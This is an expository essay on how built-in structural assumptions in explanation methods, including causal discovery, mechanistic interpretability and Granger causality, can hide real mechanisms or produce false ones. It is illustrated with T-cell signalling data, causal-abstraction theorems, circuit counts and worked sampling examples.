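# Do built-in causal assumptions bias what explanation methods can find?

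## What explanation methods assume, and how an assumption can hide a mechanism

An explanation method, or explainer, is a procedure that uses data from a system, or access to it, to describe what produces the system's behaviour. The system may be a cell, a brain or a trained neural network. The description names parts and the influences among them, which together form a mechanism. In practice, an explainer restricts the form of its answer before it looks at the data, for example by assuming that causes never run in a circle or that only a few parts matter. These restrictions are its structural assumptions. They make the search small enough for a computer to finish, but they can also decide part of the result in advance. An explainer has a blind spot if its assumptions prevent it from reporting some kind of mechanism, or lead it to report that mechanism as absent, however much data it gets.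 It makes a false discovery when it reports a mechanism that the system does not have.

In *Causal Protein-Signaling Networks Derived from Multiparameter Single-Cell Data*, Sachs, Perez and colleagues (2005) measured 11 signalling molecules at once in each of thousands of human T cells, a type of immune cell. They did this under nine conditions, seven of which used a reagent that activates or inhibits particular molecules. They then fitted a Bayesian network to the data, which is a diagram of arrows in which each variable depends, with some probability, on the variables that point to it. The result had 17 arrows. Biologists already regarded 15 of these links as well established, including the arrow from the protein Raf to the protein Mek. Three other well-established links were missing. Sachs and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that a Bayesian network cannot contain loops, whereas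 cell signalling has many feedback loops.

Mooij and Heskes (2013), in *Cyclic Causal Discovery from Continuous Equilibrium Data*, reanalyzed eight of the experimental conditions with a method that permits loops. They found evidence for three loops among the proteins: between Mek and PKC, between Mek and PKA, and between Akt and Erk. When they forbade loops, the method reversed the Raf–Mek arrow, so that Mek appeared to cause Raf. This reversal has some basis in the data, because a drug that inhibits Mek also changes the amount of Raf. Influence therefore seems to run from Mek back to Raf as well, but a diagram without loops can show only one of the two directions. Both versions of the method used the same cells and measurements, and differed only in whether they allowed loops.

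### Three fields and the access they have

The same difficulty arises in three fields that have very different access to the systems they study. One is causal discovery, which infers a graph of causes and effects from data, often just a table of measurements, sometimes with a few experiments added. According to *Differentiable Cyclic Causal Discovery Under Unmeasured Confounders* (2025), most causal discovery methods assume that the graph has no loops and that the table includes every common cause of the measured variables, and both assumptions are often unrealistic in biology.

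Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations of trained neural networks, gives researchers the best access of the three. They can read every activation in the network, overwrite any of them and run the network again, but they still need assumptions to interpret the results. For example, if overwriting one component changes the output, researchers can conclude that the behaviour normally runs through that component only if they assume that the overwriting did not activate a parallel circuit that is otherwise inactive. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examined ten papers in the field and found that none had a section stating such assumptions. Two coders found none in the titles and abstracts of 30 papers either, though an abstract is an unlikely place for such a section. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) showed that the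 choice of tool matters too, because different designs of sparse autoencoder (a small network that rewrites activations as sums of a few dictionary directions) recover different concepts from the same activations.

Neuroscientists can record, stimulate or silence only a tiny fraction of the neurons in a brain. Every recorded neuron receives input from others that nobody recorded, so anyone modeling the recorded neurons has to make some assumption about the rest.

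### Causal graphs and identification

Sachs and colleagues illustrate the basic ideas with four hypothetical molecules. X influences Y, and Y influences both Z and W:

X → Y,  Y → Z,  Y → W

In this causal graph, each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. The graph has only three arrows, but every pair of variables correlates because all four levels rise and fall together across many cells. Among cells with the same level of Y, however, X no longer helps to predict Z. X and Z are conditionally independent given Y, which means that once Y is known, learning one of them gives no further information about the other. Z and W are also conditionally independent given Y.

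The Markov condition makes this general: each variable is independent of its non-effects once its direct causes are known. For the four molecules it lets the joint probability split into one factor per variable:

P(x, y, z, w) = P(x) · P(y | x) · P(z | y) · P(w | y)

Given a graph, the condition implies which independences should appear in the data. Causal discovery works in the other direction, inferring a missing arrow from an observed independence. That inference also requires faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent only where the graph requires it.

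Y is a confounder of Z and W because it causes both. If Y is not measured, Z and W still correlate, even when X is held constant, because Y also varies for reasons other than X. Many methods assume causal sufficiency, meaning that the data include every common cause of the measured variables. Given only X, Z and W, such a method can explain the remaining correlation only by drawing a false arrow between Z and W. It also draws an arrow from X to Z, which is less misleading because X does influence Z through Y.

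In an intervention, a researcher sets part of the system to a chosen value from outside and observes what changes. Setting a variable to a value is different from observing that it has that value. A cell in which Y happens to be low probably has a low X as well, but a drug that forces Y down leaves X unchanged. In the usual notation, P(x | y) describes the first case and P(x | do(y)) the second.

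Identification means that the data and the stated assumptions together single out one causal answer. Passive observation does not identify the graph above, because the same independences arise if the arrows spread outward from Y, from Z through Y to the others, or from W through Y to the others. Observing a million more cells would not distinguish these four graphs. *When Everyone Can Build a Model* (van Aalst, Ribeiro and Matuszyńska, 2026) makes the general point that more samples of the same kind describe the observed behaviour more precisely but cannot separate models that predict it identically. Setting Y and measuring the other three variables would distinguish the four graphs. If only X stays unchanged, X is the source, and if all three change, Y is. In the T-cell study, an analysis of 1,200 cells without the interventional data gave ten links, none with a direction.

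In neuroscience, too, models with different mechanisms can fit the same data about equally well. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* fits a model of motor cortex to recordings. The error was essentially the same whether the network had strong internal connections or had none and was driven wholly by external inputs. The fit therefore doesn't determine how much of the activity the cortex generates itself.

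### Four ways an assumption biases a finding

**The method cannot represent the mechanism.** If the example gains a fourth arrow, from Z back to X, then X, Y and Z form a loop. Setting Y now changes Z, which changes X. In a graph without loops, this result forces any arrow between X and Y to point from Y to X, which reverses the true arrow, much as happened with Raf and Mek. A graph in which X is only an effect implies that a drug acting on X would change nothing else, but in the real system all three other molecules would respond.

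A method designed for loop-free systems can still give correct output when a system has feedback. *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles* (Mooij and Claassen, 2020) proves this for one standard algorithm, Fast Causal Inference, applied to observational data. The proof requires that the system's equations have well-behaved solutions and that a version of faithfulness suited to loops holds. The algorithm returns a summary of what all the compatible graphs have in common, and it can leave a direction open where a Bayesian network has to pick one. Whether an assumption in a method's design creates a blind spot therefore depends on how specific the method's output is.

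**The method can express the mechanism but penalises it.** Many methods score a candidate graph by its fit to the data, minus a penalty for each arrow. Without the penalty, they would add arrows that only fit noise, because an extra arrow almost always improves the fit. But suppose a real, weak arrow improves the fit by 0.01 per observation (in log-likelihood, the usual measure). If the method subtracts 0.05 per arrow from the average fit, it prefers the false graph without the arrow at every sample size. The Bayesian information criterion, a common alternative, subtracts about half the logarithm of the sample size per arrow from the total fit. With 100 observations, the arrow improves the total fit by 1 but adds a penalty of 2.3, so the method leaves it out. With 4,000, the improvement is 40 and the penalty is 4.1, so the method includes it. Both penalties favour simple graphs, but only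 the fixed penalty on the average fit hides the arrow however much data there is. A hard limit on the number of arrows can have the same effect. Mooij and Heskes drew their three loops from graphs with at most 17 arrows. When they relaxed the limit, some evidence for another loop appeared, but the results also depended more on their other assumptions.

**The method rules out a causal link when it finds no correlation.** Systems with perfect adaptation return to their old level after a lasting disturbance, so a measurement taken at rest does not show the disturbance. *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (Blom and Mooij, 2021) analyses a model of protein signalling with this property and shows that it can lead causal discovery to unexpected results. The paper does not claim that the model is realistic, but the T-cell data contain something similar. Mooij and Heskes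 plotted Mek against Erk and saw no dependence, although biologists agree that Mek activates Erk. If the dependence is truly zero, measuring more cells will only give a more precise estimate of zero.

**The method reports a false mechanism in place of the true one.** In neural recordings, two neurons that share an unrecorded input will fire together, and fitting a model that omits this input can produce a false connection between them. Sachdeva, Bak and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning*, found that common methods typically overestimate the influence of recorded neurons on each other and underestimate that of the stimulus. Their evidence came from simulations and from recordings of visual cortex, auditory cortex and hippocampus. Adding a term for the unrecorded input did not fix the error by itself. In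 their simulations, correctly selecting which influences are present before estimating their strengths did fix it, but that procedure assumes that few influences are present.

A good fit does not rule out such errors. In a simulation by van Aalst and colleagues, a drug lowers blood pressure, but confounding makes pressure appear to rise with dose in a regression on dose alone. Of the sets of variables they compared, the best fit came from a larger set that included a shared effect of unobserved causes of dose and pressure, but the dose coefficient still had the wrong sign.

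### Telling a blind spot from a shortage of data

A method can also miss a mechanism because it has too little data. When Sachs and colleagues cut their data from 5,400 cells to 420, accuracy fell by 11 arrows. Both runs used the same assumptions, so the loss was due to the amount of data, and restoring the cells reversed it.

A simulation in *Structure Learning in Causal Cyclic Networks* (Itani, Ohannessian and colleagues, 2010) clearly separates the two causes of error. It compared a method that allows loops with ordinary Bayesian network learning, on a network of 14 variables and 16 arrows that had one loop of three variables and another of four. The table gives the paper's counts, with missed arrows calculated from the total of 16.

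| Method | Data points per experiment | Correct | Reversed | Missed | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops allowed | 1,000 | 14 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Loops allowed | 2,000 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Loops allowed | 4,000 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No loops | 1,000 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| No loops | 2,000 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| No loops | 4,000 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The method that allows loops only made errors by missing arrows, and it stopped making them with more data. The standard, loop-free method also stopped missing arrows by 2,000 data points, but it kept reversing some, and at 4,000 it had added two that don't exist. More data might remove some of these errors, but at least two would remain, because a graph without loops must get at least one arrow wrong in each of the system's two loops. Itani and colleagues call the comparison inherently unfair because the standard method was never meant for loops.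 That matters for ranking the methods, but the simulation still shows what happens when someone applies the standard method to a system with feedback.

Showing that an assumption hides a mechanism therefore requires knowing from another source that the mechanism exists, having enough data that a shortage can't explain the miss, and finding the mechanism in the same data with a second method that makes a different assumption. Without the outside knowledge, the second method's finding could be a false positive. The second method is needed because the first would also miss the mechanism if the data contained no trace of it.

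The T-cell case only partly meets this standard. The sample is large, and the feedback is real. *Negative feedback regulation of the ERK1/2 MAPK pathway* (Lake, Corrêa and Müller, 2016) reviews biochemical experiments in which Erk, which Mek activates, chemically modifies Raf and Mek, mostly dampening their activity. But the methods that allow loops find different loops. Mooij and Heskes reported three loops, none of which joins Raf to Mek or any other pair whose link the original network had missed. They also concede that the drugs may have hit more than their intended targets, which would explain the change in Raf without any feedback. *RECLAIM* (Sethuraman and Fekri, 2026) does report a two-way link between Raf and Mek, using a method that allows for loops and measurement noise. Even this link matches the biochemistry only loosely, since much of the known feedback to Raf comes from Erk,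 which is also in the data.

The usual benchmark cannot show whether allowing loops helps a method find real ones, because its reference graph, taken from the 2005 study, has none. The benchmark counts the changes needed to turn a method's graph into the reference graph, so including the documented arrow from Erk back to Raf would add one to a method's count. Sethuraman and Fekri's method, which allows loops, ties at 19 with one that forbids them.

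## Whether an explainer can do without assumptions

One response to blind spots is to drop the structural assumptions and let the evidence decide. A short argument concludes that no explainer can do this:

1. Several different mechanisms fit the same evidence.
2. The evidence alone cannot choose among them.
3. So whatever does choose is an assumption.

The argument concerns explainers that report a single mechanism. An explainer that lists every mechanism compatible with the evidence does not choose among them, although it may need assumptions to produce the list. The first two premises may be true for some kinds of evidence and false for others, so they need separate tests for passive observation, intervention and full access to a system.

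### Chains, forks and colliders

Three variables are enough to test the first premise on observational data. Under the Markov condition, the chain A → B → C and the fork A ← B → C factor as follows:

Chain: P(a, b, c) = P(a) · P(b | a) · P(c | b)

Fork: P(a, b, c) = P(b) · P(a | b) · P(c | b)

By Bayes' rule, P(a) · P(b | a) equals P(b) · P(a | b), so a fork (A ← B → C) can generate any data that a chain (A → B → C) can. Suppose that in a chain, A is on half the time, B matches A 90% of the time, and C matches B 90% of the time. A fork in which B is on half the time, and A and C each match it 90% of the time, gives the same joint probabilities, with all three variables on in 40.5% of cases. Both graphs imply the same single independence, between A and C given B.

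Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent. The chain A → B → C, the reversed chain A ← B ← C and the fork A ← B → C are all equivalent, but the collider A → B ← C is not equivalent to them. In a collider, A and C are independent but usually become dependent once B is known. Suppose A and C are fair coins, and B is on when at least one of them shows heads. A then shows heads in two-thirds of the cases where B is on, and in all of those where C shows tails. In general, two loop-free graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no direct link.

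The first premise therefore holds for the chain and the fork, though the same data can rule out the collider. Leaving the links A–B and B–C without arrowheads avoids choosing between the chain and the fork. But this still relies on faithfulness, because without that assumption an independence could come from two influences that happen to cancel.

An intervention distinguishes the two graphs, because forcing B on leaves A on half the time in the chain but raises that to 90% in the fork. More generally, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Same behavior, different mechanism* that a finite experiment can establish a claim about a mechanism only if every mechanism that would make the claim false gives results that differ from the real ones by at least some fixed amount. One of their examples compares a recurrent network, in which signals travel in loops, with a feed-forward chain that has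 the same relation between input and output at the delay tested. No number of input–output trials at that delay can distinguish the two. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four. The second premise is therefore true for some kinds of evidence but false for richer ones.

### What full access leaves open

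Researchers with full access to a trained neural network already know which units influence which. But they usually want an algorithm with a few named variables that describes what all those units compute. Several algorithms may fit, so the argument about assumptions also applies to the choice among them.

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its variables correspond to parts of the network and interventions on the two have matching effects. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) expresses this as a requirement that running the detailed model and then translating the result must give the same outcome as translating first and then running the simple model.

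Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions. In the hierarchical equality task, for instance, a network receives two pairs of symbols and must output yes if both pairs match or neither does. One candidate algorithm computes L, whether the left pair matches, and R, whether the right pair matches, and outputs yes if L and R agree. For the input "circle circle, star star", L and R are both true, so the output is yes. For a second input, "circle square, star star", L is false. The researchers run the network on the first input but replace the activations they have assigned to L with their values from the second. In the algorithm, the same swap makes L false and leaves R true, so the output becomes no. If the network also outputs no, it passes the trial. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of trials it passes.

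Networks often spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information, so there may be no separate set of neurons to overwrite. An alignment map, φ, describes a layer's activations in new coordinates, and the researchers then swap coordinates instead of neurons:

h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h_first), with the coordinates for L taken from φ(h_second))

Here h_first and h_second are the layer's activations on the two inputs. The map has to be invertible, so that every set of coordinates corresponds to exactly one set of activations. Most studies allow only linear maps, often just rotations. This reflects the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode concepts in linear subspaces of their activations, such as single directions. Linear maps have been useful. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a study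 of a network trained on hierarchical equality, in which researchers could not match the algorithm to sets of neurons but could do so after rotating a layer's activations.

### Unrestricted maps fit every algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction does not require linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers may use any invertible map, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, provided that a few conditions hold. Two conditions do most of the work:

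- **Input-injectivity:** two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer. The paper proves that transformers, the standard design for language models, have this property with probability one when their weights are random.
- **Output-surjectivity:** in every layer, each possible answer has at least one setting of the activations that produces it.

The set of inputs must also be countable, which is true of the set of all texts. The network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, plus a spare coordinate in each layer.

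The proof constructs the map layer by layer, but a single layer with two coordinates shows the idea. Input-injectivity means that the activations identify the input, so the map can give each input its own number in every coordinate. Say the first input above gets (1.1, 1.2) and the second gets (2.1, 2.2), with the first coordinate assigned to L. Without a swap, the inverse map restores the original activations and the network gives its usual output. Swapping L gives (2.1, 1.2), a combination that no input produces, so the inverse map can send it to any activations not already in use. The two numbers show that L comes from the second input and everything else from the first. The algorithm would output no in that case, so the inverse map sends the combination to activations that make the network output no. Output-surjectivity guarantees that such activations exist. Small changes to them don't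 change the output, so there are more than enough for every possible swap.

In this construction, the map carries out the algorithm, and the network contributes only a distinct state for each input and at least one state for each answer. Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that loose rules for matching physical states to computational ones make it trivial for a system to implement a computation.

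Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved an earlier result of this form in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019). They showed that no method can use unlabelled data alone to distinguish a set of independent underlying factors from infinitely many scrambled versions of them, so a method that recovers the factors must build in assumptions about the model and the data.

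To test whether maps that exist in principle can be learned in practice, Sutter and colleagues trained invertible neural networks to serve as alignment maps. On hierarchical equality, these maps reached over 80% interchange-intervention accuracy when applied to a small network with random weights. In trained networks, linear maps made the algorithm's variables appear much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones. Non-linear maps found them about equally well in every layer, so the variables' apparent location depended on the kind of map.

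The second task was indirect object identification. A sentence introduces Juana and Kristi, then stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to, so the correct next word is "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm with randomly initialised language models at 100% accuracy, for every size tested from 31 million to 410 million parameters. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can already do the task.

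Training affected how complex a map had to be. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map aligned it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training, whereas maps with one or two layers did so only later. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. The complexity of the map a network needs therefore seems to provide information that a high accuracy score does not. Sutter and colleagues thought this intuitively supported the linear representation hypothesis, but they could not justify the intuition formally.

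The experiments also show limits to what flexible maps can do. A third algorithm for the equality task stayed near 50%, the level of chance, under every map. Follow-up experiments suggest that the maps were too small, since the network's activations contained the necessary information. On the language task, maps trained with one set of names scored poorly on sentences with other names.

### Counting explanations in small networks

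Explanations can be non-unique even without elaborate maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to list the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

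The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR on their own. They found 85 perfect circuits. Each could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in an average of 535.8 consistent ways. They then started from an algorithm instead and looked for neurons that matched its variables. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

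As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

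These counts overstate the variety because circuits that differ by a single connection are counted separately. But the first premise requires only two incompatible explanations that pass the same test, and even the XOR network has those.

Evidence from language models is more mixed. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a reason to expect many circuits there too. If an output is approximately a sum of many small contributions, different subsets of them can add up to nearly the same total, and the model's choice stays the same as long as its top answer leads by some margin. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found different circuits for the same task in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and reports that they are functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that the alternative circuits it found are not interchangeable. Interchangeable circuits may be several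 routes to one computation, whereas circuits that behave differently are rival explanations. The model's confidence may also matter, since *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

### Restricting the map

The most direct reply to the theorem is to allow only linear maps, which blocks the construction in the proof but assumes the linear representation hypothesis. One argument for this hypothesis is that later parts of a network can easily read linearly encoded information. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly. They do cite small recurrent networks that do so when trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position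 in the vector's order of magnitude. Allowing only linear maps therefore reduces false discoveries but would miss variables like these.

Linear maps can also produce false discoveries. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a language model with an extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine (−1) or feminine (+1) and has no effect on anything. Elsewhere, the model has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose that negative values on this direction give a singular verb, and that two sentences, one about a man and one about a woman, both have the value −0.5. An alignment map can turn these two axes by 45 degrees, so that its new coordinates are proportional to their sum and difference:

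| | Gender | Verb number | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence about a man | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Sentence about a woman | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Man's sentence with the woman's sum | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

After the swap, the verb value is positive and the model produces a plural verb. Gender appears to control verb number, although the model never uses the gender neuron. The paper calls such a combination a parasite feature. It proves that suitable linear maps exist whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output.

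The paper found a less artificial case in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. One hypothesis, from an interpretability benchmark, was that such a model might use a "carry" variable. If so, replacing the carry value in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map succeeded. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the one that changed the answer by ten. Deleting both directions left accuracy at 98.8%, so the model barely needed them for addition. The paper notes that networks can compensate for deleted parts, so this is strong evidence rather than proof.

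*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a tighter restriction, allowing only linear maps that cannot lengthen any vector. But *Parasite Features* also proves a version of its theorem for rotations, which preserve every length, though under stricter conditions. As a further safeguard, researchers can check whether the direction that separates the inputs also steers the output, as it largely did for ordinary subject-verb agreement.

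### Preferring the simplest explanation

If many explanations pass, an explainer could choose the one with the simplest map, the shortest algorithm or the smallest circuit. Sparse autoencoders have a related preference built in, which limits the concepts they can recover. Geiger and colleagues suggest that, because people and neural networks both tend to learn in ways that favour short descriptions, a compact algorithm may well be close to what a trained network has learned. This argument depends on the assumptions that the network in question has this tendency and that the explainer measures simplicity in suitable units.

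Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their networks. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. With alignment maps, one must also decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map, and the researchers who proved the theorem know of no principled way to do so.

In work by He and colleagues, looking for the smallest circuit did sometimes pick out a single one. They studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and in five models of the same design that differed only in their random seed. The circuits were made of attention heads, which move information between words, and each model has 144 heads. In each of the five models, exactly one pair of heads was enough to carry the answer, but in GPT-2 small no pair was enough. When they set the required success rate at 95%, however, some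 of the five models needed three heads. In one, the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while its accuracy on the task stayed steady. The smallest circuit can therefore be unique and still depend on a threshold the researchers chose.

### Accepting several explanations

A third reply is to accept more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If two explanations of a network both predict what interventions will do, a user may not need to choose between them. This assumes that the user knows which interventions matter. Two circuits can match on every input in a test set yet imply different results when an engineer removes a component that only one of them contains.

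Geiger and colleagues take this approach further in reply to the 2025 theorem. They accept that a network implements any algorithm to which some map aligns it, because the map gives control over the network's output. But they deny that every such alignment is a good explanation, because a good explanation should also predict behaviour on inputs that were not used to find it. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces using a general judgement of sameness, that algorithm should predict that the child will also succeed with pairs of arrows. By this standard, the maps that failed on new names in the language task explain little, despite their high scores on familiar names.

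The prediction test uses evidence that the original accuracy score left out, so it can reject some explanations without favoring linear or simple ones. Researchers who use it must still assume that they know which new inputs belong to the same task, and that the network handles those inputs with the same mechanism. If a network used one mechanism for familiar names and another for new ones, a correct account of the first mechanism would fail the test.

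An explainer can also make a claim that several mechanisms would satisfy, such as "some set of at most two heads carries the answer", which can be true even if several sets do. In seven language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues tested 223 such claims and established 220 of them at a limited risk of error. They did not need to assume that the circuit was unique or that the model encoded the answer linearly. They did have to decide what counts as a component, what success rate is high enough and how to intervene, which are the kinds of choice that Lin and Liu want papers to disclose. The choice of intervention can reverse the result. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with values from other inputs led to opposite conclusions about the same neurons.

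## Granger causality: causes come first and improve prediction

Passive observation cannot distinguish the chain A → B → C from the fork A ← B → C, but the order of events in time sometimes can. If A always changes before B, B is unlikely to cause A. In the 1960s, the economist Clive Granger turned this idea, which he credited to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, into a statistical test. A series A Granger-causes a series B if their past values together predict B better than B's past values alone.

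The test is popular in neuroscience because it needs only recordings over time, with no intervention. It assumes that a cause comes before its effect and carries information about the effect that nothing else in the analysis carries.

### Two regressions and a ratio

To test whether x drives y, an analyst predicts y twice, once from its own past and once from the past of both series:

Reduced: y(t) = a₁y(t−1) + a₂y(t−2) + … + residual

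Full: y(t) = b₁y(t−1) + b₂y(t−2) + … + c₁x(t−1) + c₂x(t−2) + … + residual

The statistician John Geweke proposed the usual measure of the difference:

F = ln(residual variance without x's past / residual variance with it)

F is zero if x's past does not improve the prediction, and it grows as the improvement grows. If the recording contains other series, the analyst can add their pasts to both regressions, so that F measures only the improvement from x's past beyond what the other series already provide. This is called conditional Granger causality.

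Suppose x is white noise, meaning that each value is a new random draw unrelated to the earlier ones, and y follows x one step later with some noise e of its own:

y(t) = x(t−1) + e(t)

Both x and e have variance 1. The past of y doesn't help predict its next value, so the reduced regression leaves all of y's variance of 2 unexplained. The full regression leaves only e's variance of 1. F from x to y is therefore ln 2, or about 0.69. Nothing in the past of either series predicts x, so F from y to x is zero, and the test correctly identifies the link and its direction.

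### Sampling too slowly

Now suppose the equipment stores only every second step. The value y(10) depends on x(9), but the recording contains only x(8) and x(10), which are unrelated to x(9). The stored series are therefore independent, and F is zero. The mechanism has not changed, so raising x at step 9 would still raise y at step 10. Granger causality would miss this effect even with a longer recording at the same rate.

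Most real signals depend partly on their own past values, which reduces the loss. If x keeps 90% of its previous value at each step and adds new noise of variance 1, F is 0.91 at full sampling, 0.49 when we sample every second step and 0.04 when we sample every tenth. A long enough recording would still reveal the link at the slowest rate, although each hour of recording yields a tenth as many samples as full sampling.

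Slow sampling can also produce false discoveries. Suppose x is again white noise, z follows x by one step, and y follows z by one step, with z and y each adding noise of variance 1. When every step is recorded, conditional Granger causality finds both links and correctly gives the direct link from x to y a score of zero. When only every second step is recorded, it misses both links, because each takes one step and the samples are two steps apart. It still detects the two-step effect of x on y, with F = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41, so the analysis wrongly shows x driving y directly, with no role for z.

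An influence that takes less than one sampling step shows up as a correlation between values recorded at the same time. If y(t) = x(t) + e(t) in the stored data, F is zero in both directions. Geweke's separate measure of same-time dependence is 0.69 here, but it has no direction. Functional MRI is especially prone to this problem because it typically takes an image every second or two, while signals pass between neurons in milliseconds.

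Barnett and Seth (2016), in *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes*, calculated how the sampling interval affects F in a model where one signal drives another after a 30 ms delay. F decayed exponentially once the interval exceeded the delay. It also dipped sharply for intervals between 15 and 30 ms, and came close to zero there if the effect of past inputs on the receiving signal faded quickly. Discarding samples can therefore sometimes make a link easier to detect. The model never produced a false link from receiver to sender, though Barnett and Seth note that slow sampling does create false links in other systems. They recommend choosing the sampling rate based on what is known about the delays, so the analyst needs some knowledge of the mechanism before looking for it.

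### Influences that leave the average unchanged

The phrase "improves the prediction" also contains a choice. Geweke's measure compares squared errors, so it only registers an influence that shifts the expected value of y. Suppose instead that x controls how widely y varies:

y(t) = √(0.5 + 0.5·x(t−1)²) · e(t)

The best guess for y is always zero, with or without x's past, and the residual variance averages 1 either way, so F is zero. But y's variance is 0.5 after x has been 0, and 2.5 after x has been 2. Similarly, in financial markets, turbulence in one asset's price helps predict turbulence in another's, but not whether the second price will rise or fall.

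In *Mask2Cause*, Muhammad, Shivkant and Subramani (2026) trained a transformer to predict the mean and variance of each series while learning a table of which series may influence which. They tested it on simulated data in which every link between different series affected only the variance. They measured success by the chance that a true link gets a higher score than a non-link, which is 50% for guessing. Their model reached 100%, while a version trained on squared error reached 52%. The test suits the model well because the simulated noise is Gaussian, as the model assumes. Neither version would detect an influence that changed how lopsided y's distribution was but left its mean and variance the same.

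### Hidden drivers with unequal delays

If a confounder reaches one series before another, the early series will help to predict the late one. Let h be unrecorded white noise, and let

a(t) = h(t−1) + noise,  b(t) = h(t−2) + noise

with all variances 1. Then a(t−1) and b(t) both contain h(t−2). Predicting b from its own past leaves a variance of 2, and adding a's past lowers this to 1.5, so F from a to b is ln(2/1.5) ≈ 0.29. F from b to a is zero. The result looks like a clean one-way influence, but forcing a to a new value would do nothing to b. With equal delays, white noise h would leave only a same-time correlation. If h had memory, equal delays would produce false links in both directions, because each series would help the other to track h.

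Recording h removes the error, because conditional Granger causality then assigns no credit to a. Granger's definition refers to everything that could be known at the time, a "universe of information", and a test on a few recorded channels only approximates it. Defenders can fairly attribute the false link to the approximation, not the definition. But no brain recording comes near the full universe, so users of the method always work with the approximation.

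To measure how much a hidden driver disturbs their method, Muhammad and colleagues simulated ten observed series and one hidden series that drove four of the ten. On linear systems, false links among those four scored 10% higher than other non-links when the model predicted variances, and 22% higher when it used squared error. The chance of ranking a true link above a non-link fell from 100% to about 80%. On Lorenz-96, a chaotic toy model of the atmosphere, the false links scored only about 1% higher, and that chance stayed at 98% or higher. The researchers speculate that the non-linear dynamics leave less of the hidden driver's signature in any pair of series. They made the hidden driver only as strong as the ordinary links, so the test provides little evidence about strong hidden drivers in non-linear systems.

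### Measurement noise

Noise in the recording equipment makes true links look weaker and can also create false ones. In the earlier example, x has 90% memory and a variance of about 5.3, and y follows x. Now suppose the analyst records y exactly but x with added noise. The table gives F for an unlimited amount of data.

| Variance of the noise on x | F from x to y (true link) | F from y to x (false link) |
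|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The false link from y to x appears because y contains a second reading of x. When the direct recording of x is noisy, y's past helps estimate x's past values and so predict its next ones. At the highest noise level, the wrong direction scores higher than the right one.

Some neuroscientists guard against this by repeating the analysis with time reversed. A real influence should score higher in the original order than in reverse. *Context-dependent modulations of subthalamo-cortical synchronization during rapid reversals of movement direction* (2025), a study of people with Parkinson's disease, used this check on signals between the cortex and a deeper brain region, on the grounds that estimates of Granger causality are often biased. The check works in the example with a noise variance of 30. Reversing time raises the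 false score from 0.04 to 0.09 and lowers the true one from 0.03 to almost nothing, so only the true link passes.

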